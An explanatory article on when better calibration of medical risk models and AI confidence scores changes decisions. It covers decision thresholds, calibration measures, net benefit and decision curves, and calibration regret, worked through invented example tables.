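# When better calibration improves decisions to trust or defer to AI

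## Probabilities, thresholds and calibration

An AI system that states probabilities is calibrated when those probabilities match how often the events happen. If it is calibrated, about 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% probability of cancer have cancer. Suppose a doctor uses that figure to decide whether to order a biopsy, which is unpleasant and carries some risk of infection. If only 20% of such patients have cancer, the figure is ten percentage points too high, but this error can hurt a patient only if the doctor would have decided differently at 20%.

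Gaps of this size occur in working models. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* reports on a model that estimates cancer risk in people with iron deficiency anaemia. A predicted risk of 30% corresponded to an observed risk of around 20%. The model was accurate up to about 17%, and about 92% of the patients had predictions below 17.5%, so the overestimation at higher predicted risks did not affect most of them.

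In another kind of decision, the probability concerns the AI's own output. For example, a language model answers a question and states that it is 80% confident in the answer. The user can rely on the answer, acting on it as it stands, or refer the case to a person. Scale Labs collects models' answers and stated confidence for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Its leaderboard ranks models by how often they are right and reports how far each model's stated confidence departs from its success rate.

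People compare a predicted cancer risk, or an AI's confidence in an answer, with a cut-off to decide whether to act. Better calibration brings these numbers closer to the actual rates of cancer and correct answers. This improves the outcome only if it changes someone's decision, so the cut-off has to be set before anyone can tell whether better calibration would help.

### The decision threshold

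Let q be the chance that the patient really has cancer. Let b be the benefit of acting rightly, meaning how much better off a patient with cancer is with the biopsy than without it. Let h be the harm of acting needlessly, meaning how much worse off a patient without cancer is for having had one. Averaged over many such patients, ordering the biopsy gains q × b and loses (1 − q) × h. The two sides balance when q × b = (1 − q) × h, and solving for q gives the decision threshold:

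t = h / (b + h)

Acting has a higher expected value than leaving the patient alone exactly when the probability is above t. The threshold depends only on the ratio of b to h, since it can be written as t = 1 / (1 + b/h). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) takes this form from the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who published the model in 1975.

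b and h are each the difference in value between two outcomes. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, borrow a set of values for colorectal cancer: −100 for a missed cancer, −11 for one found early, −1 for a needless intervention and 0 for a healthy person left alone. Then b is 89 (−11 minus −100), h is 1 (0 minus −1), and t is 1/90, or about 1.1%. Anyone with those values should accept the intervention even at a risk that most people would call negligible.

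Doctors seldom write down values like these, but they can often name the threshold directly. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which implies that the doctor considers missing such a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* calculates a ratio of four for a man who would agree to the biopsy only if his risk were at least 20%.

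Researchers disagree about how high the threshold can reasonably be. Vickers and his co-authors think it is unreasonable to require a risk above 20% before a prostate biopsy, while *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* evaluates thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30% for much the same procedure. The threshold determines whether the error changes the decision for the patient with a stated risk of 30% and a real risk of 20%. A doctor with a threshold of 10% would order the biopsy at either figure, but a doctor with a threshold of 25% would order it only at the stated one.

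The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that cuts the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. For someone who would otherwise have the heart attack, b is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. For everyone else, h is 0.01. The formula gives t = 10%. If the drug were twice as effective, t would fall to 5%.

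No statistical procedure can supply this number, but researchers often pick the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity (the share of events that a model flags) plus specificity (the share of non-events that it leaves alone) minus one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object that this treats the two shares as equally important, which in medicine they almost never are. They prefer to ask clinicians for the threshold. Their running example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. Choosing 5% means accepting up to 19 needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, and choosing 40% means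 accepting up to three for every two.

The formula assumes a choice between two actions, with no way to get more information first. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer let the doctor run a test before deciding and derived two cut-offs. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and tests in between. A second opinion on an AI's output fits the same scheme, since it takes time or money and may change the decision. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic threshold no longer applies if doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment prevents, as with a recurrent blood clot, because that event is then counted twice, in both the probability and the values.

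The same algebra applies to an AI's answer, where acting means accepting the answer without checking it. Here b is what the user saves by not checking a correct answer, and h is the damage from a wrong answer that a check would have prevented. If h is nine times b, the user should accept the answer only when the chance that it is right exceeds 90%.

### Calibration and discrimination

Doctors never see q, so they compare the stated probability, p, with t. Using p in place of q is safe to the extent that the score is calibrated. The calibration curve, c(p), is the observed event frequency among cases with stated probability p. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* calls a score calibrated at a given value when c(p) = p there, and calibrated without qualification when this holds at every value. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*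 (2026) proves that a policy's expected value, when computed from calibrated probabilities, equals the value the policy will deliver on average.

The 1,000 cases below are invented. They describe a score that overstates risk.

| Stated probability | Cases | Observed frequency | Events | Gap | Cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.01 | 4.0 |
| 0.15 | 250 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.07 | 17.5 |
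| 0.30 | 150 | 0.22 | 33 | 0.08 | 12.0 |
| 0.60 | 120 | 0.40 | 48 | 0.20 | 24.0 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 0.70 | 56 | 0.20 | 16.0 |
| All (invented data) | 1,000 | 0.173 | 173 | | 73.5 |

In all, 173 cases (17.3%) have the event. Of the 150 patients with a stated probability of 30%, 33 had cancer, so c(0.30) is 0.22.

This score is badly calibrated but still ranks patients well. The ability to rank cases is called discrimination, and it is separate from calibration. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means perfect ranking. The AUC for the invented cases is about 0.82.

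The AUC depends only on the rank order of predictions, not on their size. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this by dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The AUC doesn't change, but a man at 40% risk is told that his risk is 4% and declines the biopsy. Milder versions of this problem occur with real models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of two British models of cardiovascular risk on two million patients. NICE Framingham had a marginally higher AUC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At a threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011.

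Two common causes of poor calibration are a change in patient population and overfitting. A model developed at a university hospital that sees many cancers tends to overstate risk at a regional hospital that sees few. An overfitted model, which has learned chance patterns in its development data, tends to give risks too close to 0 and 1.

Recalibration corrects the stated probabilities by replacing them with ones fitted to observed outcomes. For the invented cases, the crudest version replaces 0.30 with 0.22, 0.60 with 0.40, and so on down the table. The groups stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues applied a smoother correction with two parameters to the ADNEX predictions for 894 women, and the AUC was 0.911 before and after.

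### Four levels of calibration

Researchers use "calibrated" for conditions of very different strength. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues sort these conditions into four levels: mean, weak, moderate and strong. Each level implies the ones before it.

Mean calibration requires only that the average stated probability equal the event rate. Its simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events divided by the sum of the stated probabilities. In the invented cases, the score predicts 246.5 events and 173 occur, a ratio of 0.70. ADNEX, by contrast, predicted too few malignant tumours. Of the 894 women, 434 had one, 23% more than the model predicted (a ratio of 1.23). Because the ratio compares totals, risks that are too high for some patients can cancel risks that are too low for others. A system that gave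 every patient the event rate would have a ratio of 1 but would be no help in choosing whom to biopsy.

Weak calibration also requires the stated risks to have the right spread. To check this, the analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the log odds of the stated probability. The coefficient is the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means the spread is right, a slope below 1 means the stated risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, close to ideal. A model for obstructive coronary artery disease, which Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues use as a case study, had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck.

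The invented cases have a calibration slope of about 0.81. When the average predicted risk is about right, a slope below 1 indicates that high risks are too high and low risks too low. In these cases the average is too high, and the low risks are also too high, though by less than the high ones. Analysts therefore report the slope together with the observed-to-expected ratio or the calibration intercept, both of which measure whether risks are too high or too low overall.

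Even together, the slope and intercept summarize the calibration curve in only two numbers, so they can't show any bends in it. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose outcome depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, then fitted a model that used the raw biomarker. The slope and intercept were perfect on those same patients, as they always are when a standard logistic regression model is evaluated on the data used to fit it. But a flexible calibration curve for the same predictions deviated from the diagonal, which represents perfect calibration.

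Moderate calibration is what people usually mean by "calibration", that c(p) = p at every stated probability. Analysts check it with a calibration plot, which puts the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, either in groups or as a smooth curve. All five points of the invented table would lie below the diagonal. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues consider the plot by far the most insightful tool, since it shows where on the scale a model errs and in which direction. But it needs a lot of data. The 2016 hierarchy paper suggests at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without, so the invented sample, with 173 events, would be too small. Grouping also loses detail, because patients with quite different stated probabilities can fall in the same group.

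Even a perfect calibration plot averages over differences between patients who share a score. Among patients given a moderately calibrated risk of 30%, half could have an actual risk of 10% and the other half 50%. Strong calibration rules this out by requiring the right probability for every combination of predictor values, but hardly anyone has enough data to check it. In simulations by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, four predictors with three values each made 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person, so the observed frequency could only be 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients to build the model and another 10,000 to test it, the combinations still strayed from the plot's diagonal, where predicted and observed risks match. It took 10 million patients for each step to bring them onto it.

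The same paper therefore calls strong calibration utopian and advises modellers to aim for moderate calibration. It supports this advice with a proof that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model have at least as much net benefit as treating everyone or treating no one. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus a penalty for false positives. In machine learning, the gap between moderate and strong calibration is called grouping loss.

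### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the calibration plot to a single number. It takes the gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each group, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |stated probability − observed frequency|

In the invented table, the weighted gaps add up to 73.5, and dividing by 1,000 gives an ECE of 0.0735. The stated probabilities are therefore off by a little over seven percentage points on average, but they are off by only one point for 400 patients and by twenty for another 200. Rothblum and Yona also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which here is 0.20. For Humanity's Last Exam, Scale Labs uses the root mean square of the gaps, which gives more weight to large gaps because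 it squares them before averaging.

Because the ECE ignores the sign of each gap, it doesn't distinguish overstated risk from understated risk. If 22% of the cases at 0.15 had the event, instead of the 8% in the table, the gap would still be seven points and the ECE would still be 0.0735, but the score would now understate the risk of those 250 patients. The ECE also depends on how cases are grouped. Pooling all five groups in the altered data into one makes the overstatement and understatement partly cancel. The average stated probability is 0.2465 and the event rate is 0.208, so the ECE drops to 0.0385 with no change in any prediction.

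Finer groups can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated, because frequencies in small groups are noisy. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each and scored a model that used the exactly correct probabilities. Its ECE averaged 0.033. The ADNEX results show the same upward bias. After recalibration the ECE was 0.017, but the 95% interval from resampling ran from 0.019 to 0.050, entirely above the estimate. A measured ECE of 0.02 or 0.03 in a sample of about 1,000 people is weak evidence of miscalibration. The invented table avoids this problem only because its frequencies are stipulated to be exact.

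Theorists have begun to call for better calibration measures. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) requires that a measure can be estimated accurately from a small sample and that its value gives an upper bound on the harm miscalibration can do to decisions. The paper constructs a measure that meets both requirements.

An average over cases also gives most weight to the part of the probability scale where most cases lie. In the anaemia model, about 8% of patients, including the one with the stated 30%, had predictions above 17.5%. An error of ten percentage points for each of them would add only 0.008 to the ECE, and a reader would take an ECE that low for excellent calibration.

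The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. It is calculated from individual cases, without grouping them. Its main advantage is that it is strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score. However, it combines calibration with discrimination. The invented cases have a Brier score of 0.115. Miscalibration accounts for 0.010 of that, and the remaining 0.105 comes from groups that mix cases with and without the event, which recalibration cannot separate. The score also depends on the event rate. A system that gives every patient the event rate as their probability scores 0.25 where half the patients have the event and 0.09 where one in ten does, so Brier scores from different populations are not comparable.

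The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it can order models differently from the ECE, which ignores ranking. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* reports both measures for four models tested on hospital patients with schizophrenia. The hierarchical model had the second-best Brier score, 0.141, but the worst ECE, 0.118. Its calibration slope of 2.69 suggests that its predicted risks were much too close to the average. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the order might change in a larger sample.

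Neither formula contains h, b or t. A ten-point error adds the same amount to the ECE whether or not it moves a patient's predicted probability across the doctor's threshold and so changes the decision.

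## Net benefit and decision curves

A doctor can use a decision threshold to decide what to do with one patient. Judging a model requires adding up the results for all the patients it scores. Medicine had the threshold for three decades before a convenient way to do this caught on.

Pauker and Kassirer wrote their 1975 paper for a doctor who must decide on a treatment without knowing whether the patient has the disease. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list its assumptions in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (1999): the patient either has the one illness in question or doesn't, an effective treatment exists, and treating a healthy person does limited harm. They add that such methods won acceptance more easily for decisions about populations than about individuals.

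The need for outside data also held the approach back. A validation study records each patient's predicted probability and whether the patient had the disease, which is enough to calculate an AUC. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) point out in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* that a decision analyst must first find outside figures for the harms of a biopsy and the consequences of missing a cancer. They suspect that this is why papers on accuracy vastly outnumber papers on the value of decisions.

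Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin avoided this obstacle in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They reasoned that the probability of disease at which a patient would accept treatment reflects how that patient weighs the two kinds of error, so this threshold can replace the missing figures. In their example, a surgeon removing a cancerous prostate must decide whether to remove the seminal vesicles as well. As Talluri and Shete explain in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* (2016), sparing the tips of the vesicles helps preserve continence, but the cancer may return if it has already spread there, and a pathologist can confirm the spread only after the operation. Vickers and Elkin's method identified the thresholds at which a model was worth using and which of several models was best.

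Net benefit is much older than decision curves. *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) credits it to a note that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published in 1884.

### From expected value to net benefit

Suppose a clinic biopsies every patient whose stated probability is at least t, and compare this with biopsying no one. A patient with cancer who gets a biopsy (a true positive, TP) gains b. A patient without cancer who gets one (a false positive, FP) loses h. For everyone else nothing changes. Over N patients, the average gain is:

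(TP × b − FP × h) / N

Dividing by b expresses this gain in units of one true positive:

TP/N − (FP/N) × h/b

The ratio h/b is still unknown, but the threshold supplies it. Since t = h/(b + h), it follows that 1 − t = b/(b + h), and dividing the first by the second gives t/(1 − t) = h/b. Therefore:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Kerr and colleagues call dividing by b and substituting t two mathematical "tricks", and warn that the second is legitimate only if t reflects the benefits and harms of the intervention. The formula counts missed cancers indirectly, without a separate term, because the clinic doesn't gain the benefit b for each cancer it misses.

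The factor t/(1 − t) is the odds of the threshold, and an example shows why it is the right weight. If five patients each have a 20% chance of cancer, on average one has it and four don't. A doctor whose threshold is 20% is indifferent about whether to biopsy this group, so for that doctor the benefit of finding one cancer must equal the harm of four needless biopsies.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, call this weight an exchange rate. An importer who buys wine for €1 million and sells it for $1.5 million can't subtract one from the other until both are in the same currency. At $1.25 to the euro, the profit is $250,000. Net benefit likewise converts needless biopsies into an equivalent number of cancers found before subtracting them.

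Take the 1,000 invented cases again, with a threshold of 20%. The clinic acts on the 350 patients with stated probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. Of these, 137 have cancer and 213 don't, so the net benefit is:

0.137 − 0.213 × 0.25 = 0.084

The two default strategies need no model. Biopsying everyone finds all 173 cancers but also results in 827 needless biopsies, so its net benefit is 0.173 − 0.827 × 0.25 = −0.034. Biopsying no one has a net benefit of 0. At this threshold, using the model is better than either default, and biopsying everyone is worse than biopsying no one.

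A net benefit of 0.084 is equivalent to finding 84 cancers per 1,000 patients without any unnecessary biopsies. The maximum possible net benefit is the event rate, here 0.173. Kerr and colleagues find net benefit easier to interpret when it is divided by this maximum, which gives 48% for the invented cases. Van Calster and colleagues note that decision scientists dislike this division because a model's value depends partly on how common the disease is.

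Where doctors already biopsy everyone, counting the biopsies the model avoids can be more natural. Per 1,000 patients, the invented model avoids biopsies for 614 without cancer and misses 36 who have it. If each missed cancer weighs as much as four needless biopsies, the net reduction is 614 − (4 × 36), or 470 biopsies.

### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve repeats this calculation at many thresholds and plots the results, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical. Changing the threshold changes both the cut-off and the weight. The table gives some points on the curve for the invented cases.

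| Threshold | Cases acted on | True positives | False positives | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 173 | 827 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| 10% | 600 | 157 | 443 | 0.108 | 0.081 |
| 20% | 350 | 137 | 213 | 0.084 | −0.034 |
| 30% | 350 | 137 | 213 | 0.046 | −0.181 |
| 50% | 200 | 104 | 96 | 0.008 | −0.654 |
| 60% | 200 | 104 | 96 | −0.040 | −1.068 |

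The best strategy at a given threshold is the one whose line is highest there. Acting on no one is a flat line at zero. The line for acting on everyone starts at the event rate and slopes down, crossing zero where the threshold equals the event rate (17.3% here). In the table, the model ties with acting on everyone at a threshold of 5%, because no patient has a stated probability below that. It is the best of the three strategies at 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. At 60%, using the model does more harm than good, since only 40% of the patients with a stated probability of 0.60 have cancer.

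That last row doesn't matter to a urologist, because nobody insists on a 60% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy. Only thresholds that sensible doctors and patients might use are relevant, and the analyst should fix that range before drawing the curve. Vickers and colleagues show how a urologist might choose the range for high-grade prostate cancer. The lower limit is 5%, because about 5% of 70-year-olds have such a cancer and urologists don't biopsy every 70-year-old. Biopsy also causes an infection in around 4% of men, and the chance of finding a dangerous cancer ought to exceed the chance of an infection. The upper limit is 20%, roughly the risk of a man whose blood test is already "pretty much off the charts".

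The range of thresholds depends on what the model predicts. In 2008, Vickers and colleagues suggested 10% to 40% for a model of any prostate cancer, including the low-grade tumours that need no treatment. For skin cancer, where a biopsy is quick and safe, Vickers and colleagues think a threshold of 2% or 3% could be plausible.

The 2016 paper also has an example in which the best strategy changes within the reasonable range of thresholds. Of 100 hypothetical men, 25 have high-grade cancer. A new blood marker is positive in 72 men, 22 of whom have it. Compared with a biopsy for everyone, relying on the marker avoids 25 needless biopsies but misses three cancers. The marker is the better strategy only if missing a cancer is less than about eight times as bad as a needless biopsy, which corresponds to a threshold above about 11%. At a threshold of 10%, the marker has a slightly lower net benefit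 than biopsying everyone (0.164 against 0.167). At 20%, it has a higher one (0.095 against 0.063). The marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% are not enough by themselves to determine the threshold at which it becomes the better strategy.

Classical decision theory favors the strategy with the highest net benefit, however small its lead, and ignores the effort of running the model. If the model needs a magnetic resonance scan, the analyst can account for that effort by asking how many scans a doctor would accept to find one cancer, supposing the model were perfect. If the answer is 30, Vickers and colleagues subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the model's net benefit at every threshold. After this subtraction, the invented model would still have a higher net benefit than both defaults at a threshold of 20%, but at 10% its net benefit would drop to 0.074, below that of acting on everyone.

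A decision curve can also make a model look more useful than it is if the analyst draws the curve from the data used to build the model. Vickers and colleagues describe a model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, 10% of whom have the event. Such a model typically has an AUC of about 0.70 on the data used to build it, although it is useless for new patients. The original 2006 method did not correct for this. The 2008 paper tested several corrections and preferred repeated tenfold cross-validation, which predicts each patient's risk from a model fitted without that patient.

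### Proper and semi-proper measures

Net benefit measures the quality of decisions, whereas the Brier score measures the accuracy of probabilities. Statisticians describe this difference in terms of whether a measure is proper, meaning that, on average, no set of stated probabilities can score better than the correct ones. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that the correct probabilities score better on average than any others. With a semi-proper measure, some incorrect probabilities can score as well as the correct ones, and with an improper measure they can score better.

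Classification accuracy, the share of cases that a model puts on the right side of the threshold, is an improper measure and can mislead. At a threshold of 20%, the invented model is right about 751 of the 1,000 patients: the 137 true positives and the 614 patients without cancer whom it does not flag. A system that gave every patient a 10% risk would flag nobody and be right about 827. That system is more accurate, but it finds no cancers and has a net benefit of zero. Correcting the model's probabilities would still leave it right about 751 patients, because it would flag the same 350.

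Net benefit is semi-proper because, at a given threshold, it matters only whether each stated probability is above or below that threshold. For example, perfectly recalibrating the invented score lowers its ECE from 0.0735 to zero, but the same 350 patients remain above 20%, so the net benefit at that threshold is still 0.084.

Calibration can also get much worse without changing the net benefit at 20%. Replacing every probability above 20% with 0.99 and every one below it with 0 raises the ECE to about 0.25, which is terrible, but the net benefit again stays at 0.084. That is the right result for a clinic that uses the score only to select patients for biopsy at 20%, since every patient gets the same care as before. A doctor with a 50% threshold would do much worse with the altered score. They would biopsy all 350 patients whose original probability was above 20%, for a net benefit of −0.076,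 compared with 0.008 using the original score.

In their guidance on evaluating medical AI, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures against two criteria. The first is properness. The second is a clear purpose, which means that a measure should either describe only statistical performance or assess decisions in a way that weighs the two kinds of error by their consequences. Seventeen measures meet both criteria and 14 meet one. The F1 score, a popular machine learning measure that combines the share of events flagged with the share of flags that are correct, meets neither. It leaves out the patients whom a model correctly does not flag.

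Accuracy and the other classification measures are all improper, although some become semi-proper when the threshold is 50% or equals the event rate, which doctors seldom need. An improper measure can get worse when a model's probabilities improve. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, every strictly proper measure improved, while all but one of the summary measures of classification got worse.

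The guidance recommends that every study report four things:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the stated probabilities for patients with and without the event

The calibration plot and the decision curve are both included because modellers need the plot to see what needs repair, including errors that don't affect today's decision, while doctors and patients need the curve to see whether decisions would improve on average. Van Calster and colleagues consider it a mistake to conclude from good discrimination and calibration that a model is fit to guide surgery. They want confidence intervals for the other results but not necessarily for net benefit, where their use is debated.

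### The assumptions behind net benefit

The formula gives every true positive the same value and every false positive the same harm. Kerr and colleagues construct an example where this causes a problem. Two groups of patients have different thresholds, 40% in group 1 and 60% in group 2, and two models have almost identical decision curves across the whole population.

| | Model I | Model II |
|---|---|---|
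| Whole population, threshold 40% | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Group 1 alone, threshold 40% | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| Whole population, threshold 60% | 0.140 | 0.134 |
| Group 2 alone, threshold 60% | 0.140 | 0.191 |

Model I is much better than model II for group 1 and much worse for group 2, but the population curves at 40% and 60% make it look slightly better for both. This happens because model II's predictions are distributed differently in the two groups. Kerr and colleagues therefore recommend a separate decision curve for each group, with its own threshold. They do not think the method extends to single patients, and write that the curves are not useful if everyone has a personal balance of benefit and harm.

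Vickers and colleagues see less of a problem, arguing that the range of thresholds on the horizontal axis already covers the differences between patients. In their 2019 guide, they advise using a model regardless of preference if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range. The example from Kerr and colleagues shows that this advice is safe only when patients with different thresholds have similar event rates and similar distributions of predictions. These conditions may often not hold. Older patients, for instance, tolerate surgery less well, which raises their threshold, and they also have higher rates of many diseases. But separate curves require enough patients in each group, and for a first judgement on a model, the data may support only the population curve.

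The analyst must also specify the decision in advance. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) notes that some papers using the method do not say what decision the model is meant to inform. A prediction of complications after surgery could be used to select moderate-risk patients for a fitness programme before the operation, or to advise high-risk patients against surgery. Those decisions have different benefits and harms, so they need different thresholds, and a good result for one is little evidence of a good result for the other. The article makes an exception for general forecasts. Cancer patients who ask how long they have to live may use the answer to make decisions about retirement, money or a visit to their children, and no single threshold fits all of these decisions.

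The threshold must come from people's values. Each threshold stands for a different view of how bad a needless biopsy is, so the drop in net benefit from 0.108 at 10% to 0.084 at 20% does not mean that patients do better under the lower threshold. The drop partly reflects the heavier penalty for each false positive. Curves usually slope down, so choosing the threshold where the curve is highest would favour very low thresholds. In the invented cases, it would mean a threshold of practically zero and a biopsy for everyone.

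Other researchers recommend the thresholds where the model's net benefit most exceeds that of the default strategies, and these thresholds tend to be too high. *Seven Common Errors* gives the example of a cancer model that does well at thresholds between 25% and 50%, which an author might recommend for use in that range. But doctors typically biopsy at a threshold of around 10%, where this model does worse than a biopsy for everyone, so they should not use it.

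Kerr and colleagues explain that no analysis of the curve can overcome this limitation, because the underlying data contain only predicted risks and outcomes, not the harm of a biopsy or the benefit of early treatment. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* reaches the same conclusion and advises researchers who need a single threshold to carry out a health economic analysis after validating the model.

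Some critics object that this makes the method depend on a subjective number. Vickers and colleagues answer that the number is unavoidable. If a model gives a patient a 40% risk and nobody can say whether that is high or low, the model cannot guide a decision, and there is nothing for net benefit to evaluate. This argument is convincing for a model with one well-understood use. It also means that net benefit cannot evaluate a score whose users have not decided how to use it.

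Finally, the calculation assumes that people act on the threshold they have chosen. A patient who chooses 10% would have the biopsy at a predicted risk of 11% and decline it at 9%. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always follow the threshold in practice. An anxious doctor, for example, may recommend a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low. In some cases they would add an impact study, which measures how doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes change once a model is in use.

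## Which calibration errors change a decision

At a threshold of 20%, perfect recalibration of the invented score doesn't change its net benefit of 0.084. At some other thresholds, the same correction raises net benefit considerably. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for this gain that needs only the calibration curve, the threshold and the values b and h.

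### The calibration regret formula

Take all the patients with the same stated probability, p. A share c(p) of them have cancer, written c for short. If the clinic biopsies the whole group, it gains b for each patient with cancer and loses h for each patient without. The average gain per patient is:

c × b − (1 − c) × h = c × (b + h) − h

Since t = h/(b + h), h is the same as t × (b + h), and the gain simplifies to:

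(b + h) × (c − t)

The gain is positive when c is above t, so a doctor who knew the calibration curve would biopsy the group exactly then. A doctor who takes the score at face value compares p with t instead. If p and c are both above t, or both below it, the two doctors make the same decision and the calibration error costs nothing. If t lies between p and c, the doctor who trusts the score either forgoes a worthwhile biopsy or does a harmful one. Either way, the loss per patient is the size of the gain above:

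calibration regret at p = (b + h) × |c(p) − t| if p and c(p) are on opposite sides of t, and 0 otherwise

The calibration regret of a model is the average of this over all its cases.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that no decision rule using only the score can beat recalibrating it and comparing the result with t. The regret is therefore the most a doctor could gain by using the score better. A doctor who knew each patient's individual risk might do better still, and they call this additional loss grouping regret.

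In units of net benefit, b is 1 and h is t/(1 − t), so b + h is 1/(1 − t). The regret for a group on the wrong side of the threshold becomes:

|c(p) − t| / (1 − t)

The earlier patient has a stated risk of 30% and a real risk of 20%, and the doctor's threshold is 25%. The regret is 0.05/0.75, or about 0.067. Counting outcomes for 100 such patients gives the same loss. Biopsying them all finds 20 cancers and causes 80 needless biopsies. At a threshold of 25%, each needless biopsy counts as a third of a cancer found, so the total is 20 − 26.7 = −6.7, or −0.067 per patient.

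The calibration gap, |c − p|, does not appear in the formula. It affects whether c and p fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but once they do, a larger gap does no more harm for a given p. Suppose 22% of a group have cancer and the threshold for biopsy is 25%. Stated probabilities of 30% and 95% lead to the same unwarranted biopsies, so they harm patients equally.

The loss depends on the distance between the true frequency and the threshold. If 24% of the group had cancer and the threshold for a biopsy were 25%, a biopsy would be almost worth doing, so doing it by mistake would cause very little loss. If only 2% had cancer, the same mistake would cause 23 times as much. The total loss also depends on how many patients are in the group, so a serious error that affects three people in a thousand can matter less than a mild one that affects three hundred.

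The formula gives both directions of error equal weight, even though a missed cancer is much worse than a needless biopsy, because the threshold already accounts for that difference. With a threshold of 20%, biopsying a group in which 15% have cancer does exactly as much net harm as failing to biopsy a group in which 25% do.

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proposes a method that prioritizes calibration near the threshold. The formula mostly supports this, because even a small error can put a stated probability near the threshold on the wrong side of it. But large errors can cross the threshold from much further away, and they do more harm per patient. At a threshold of 20%, a patient with a stated probability of 18% and a true probability of 22% loses 0.025. A patient with a stated probability of 5% and a true probability of 60% loses 0.5, and checking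 calibration only near 20% would miss this patient.

### One score at four thresholds

The table applies the formula to the 1,000 invented cases. The ECE is 0.0735 in every row.

| Threshold | Patients on the wrong side | Their observed frequency | Loss per such patient | Net benefit, stated probabilities | Net benefit, recalibrated | Calibration regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | | | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0 |
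| 25% | 150 (stated 0.30) | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 120 (stated 0.60) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| 80% | 80 (stated 0.90) | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |

At a biopsy threshold of 25%, miscalibration loses about 8% of the net benefit the score could provide, and at 50% it loses three quarters. At 80%, using the model is worse than biopsying no one, because 80 patients get a biopsy and only 70% of them have cancer. After recalibration, no patient would have a predicted probability above 80%, so the clinic would biopsy no one and the net benefit would be zero.

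The number of patients on the wrong side of the threshold falls from 150 to 80 as the threshold rises from 25% to 80%, but the total loss grows. This is partly because the observed frequency is three points from the threshold in the 25% row and ten points away in the other two, and partly because of the factor 1/(1 − t), which rises with the threshold. At a threshold of 80%, each needless biopsy cancels out four cancers found.

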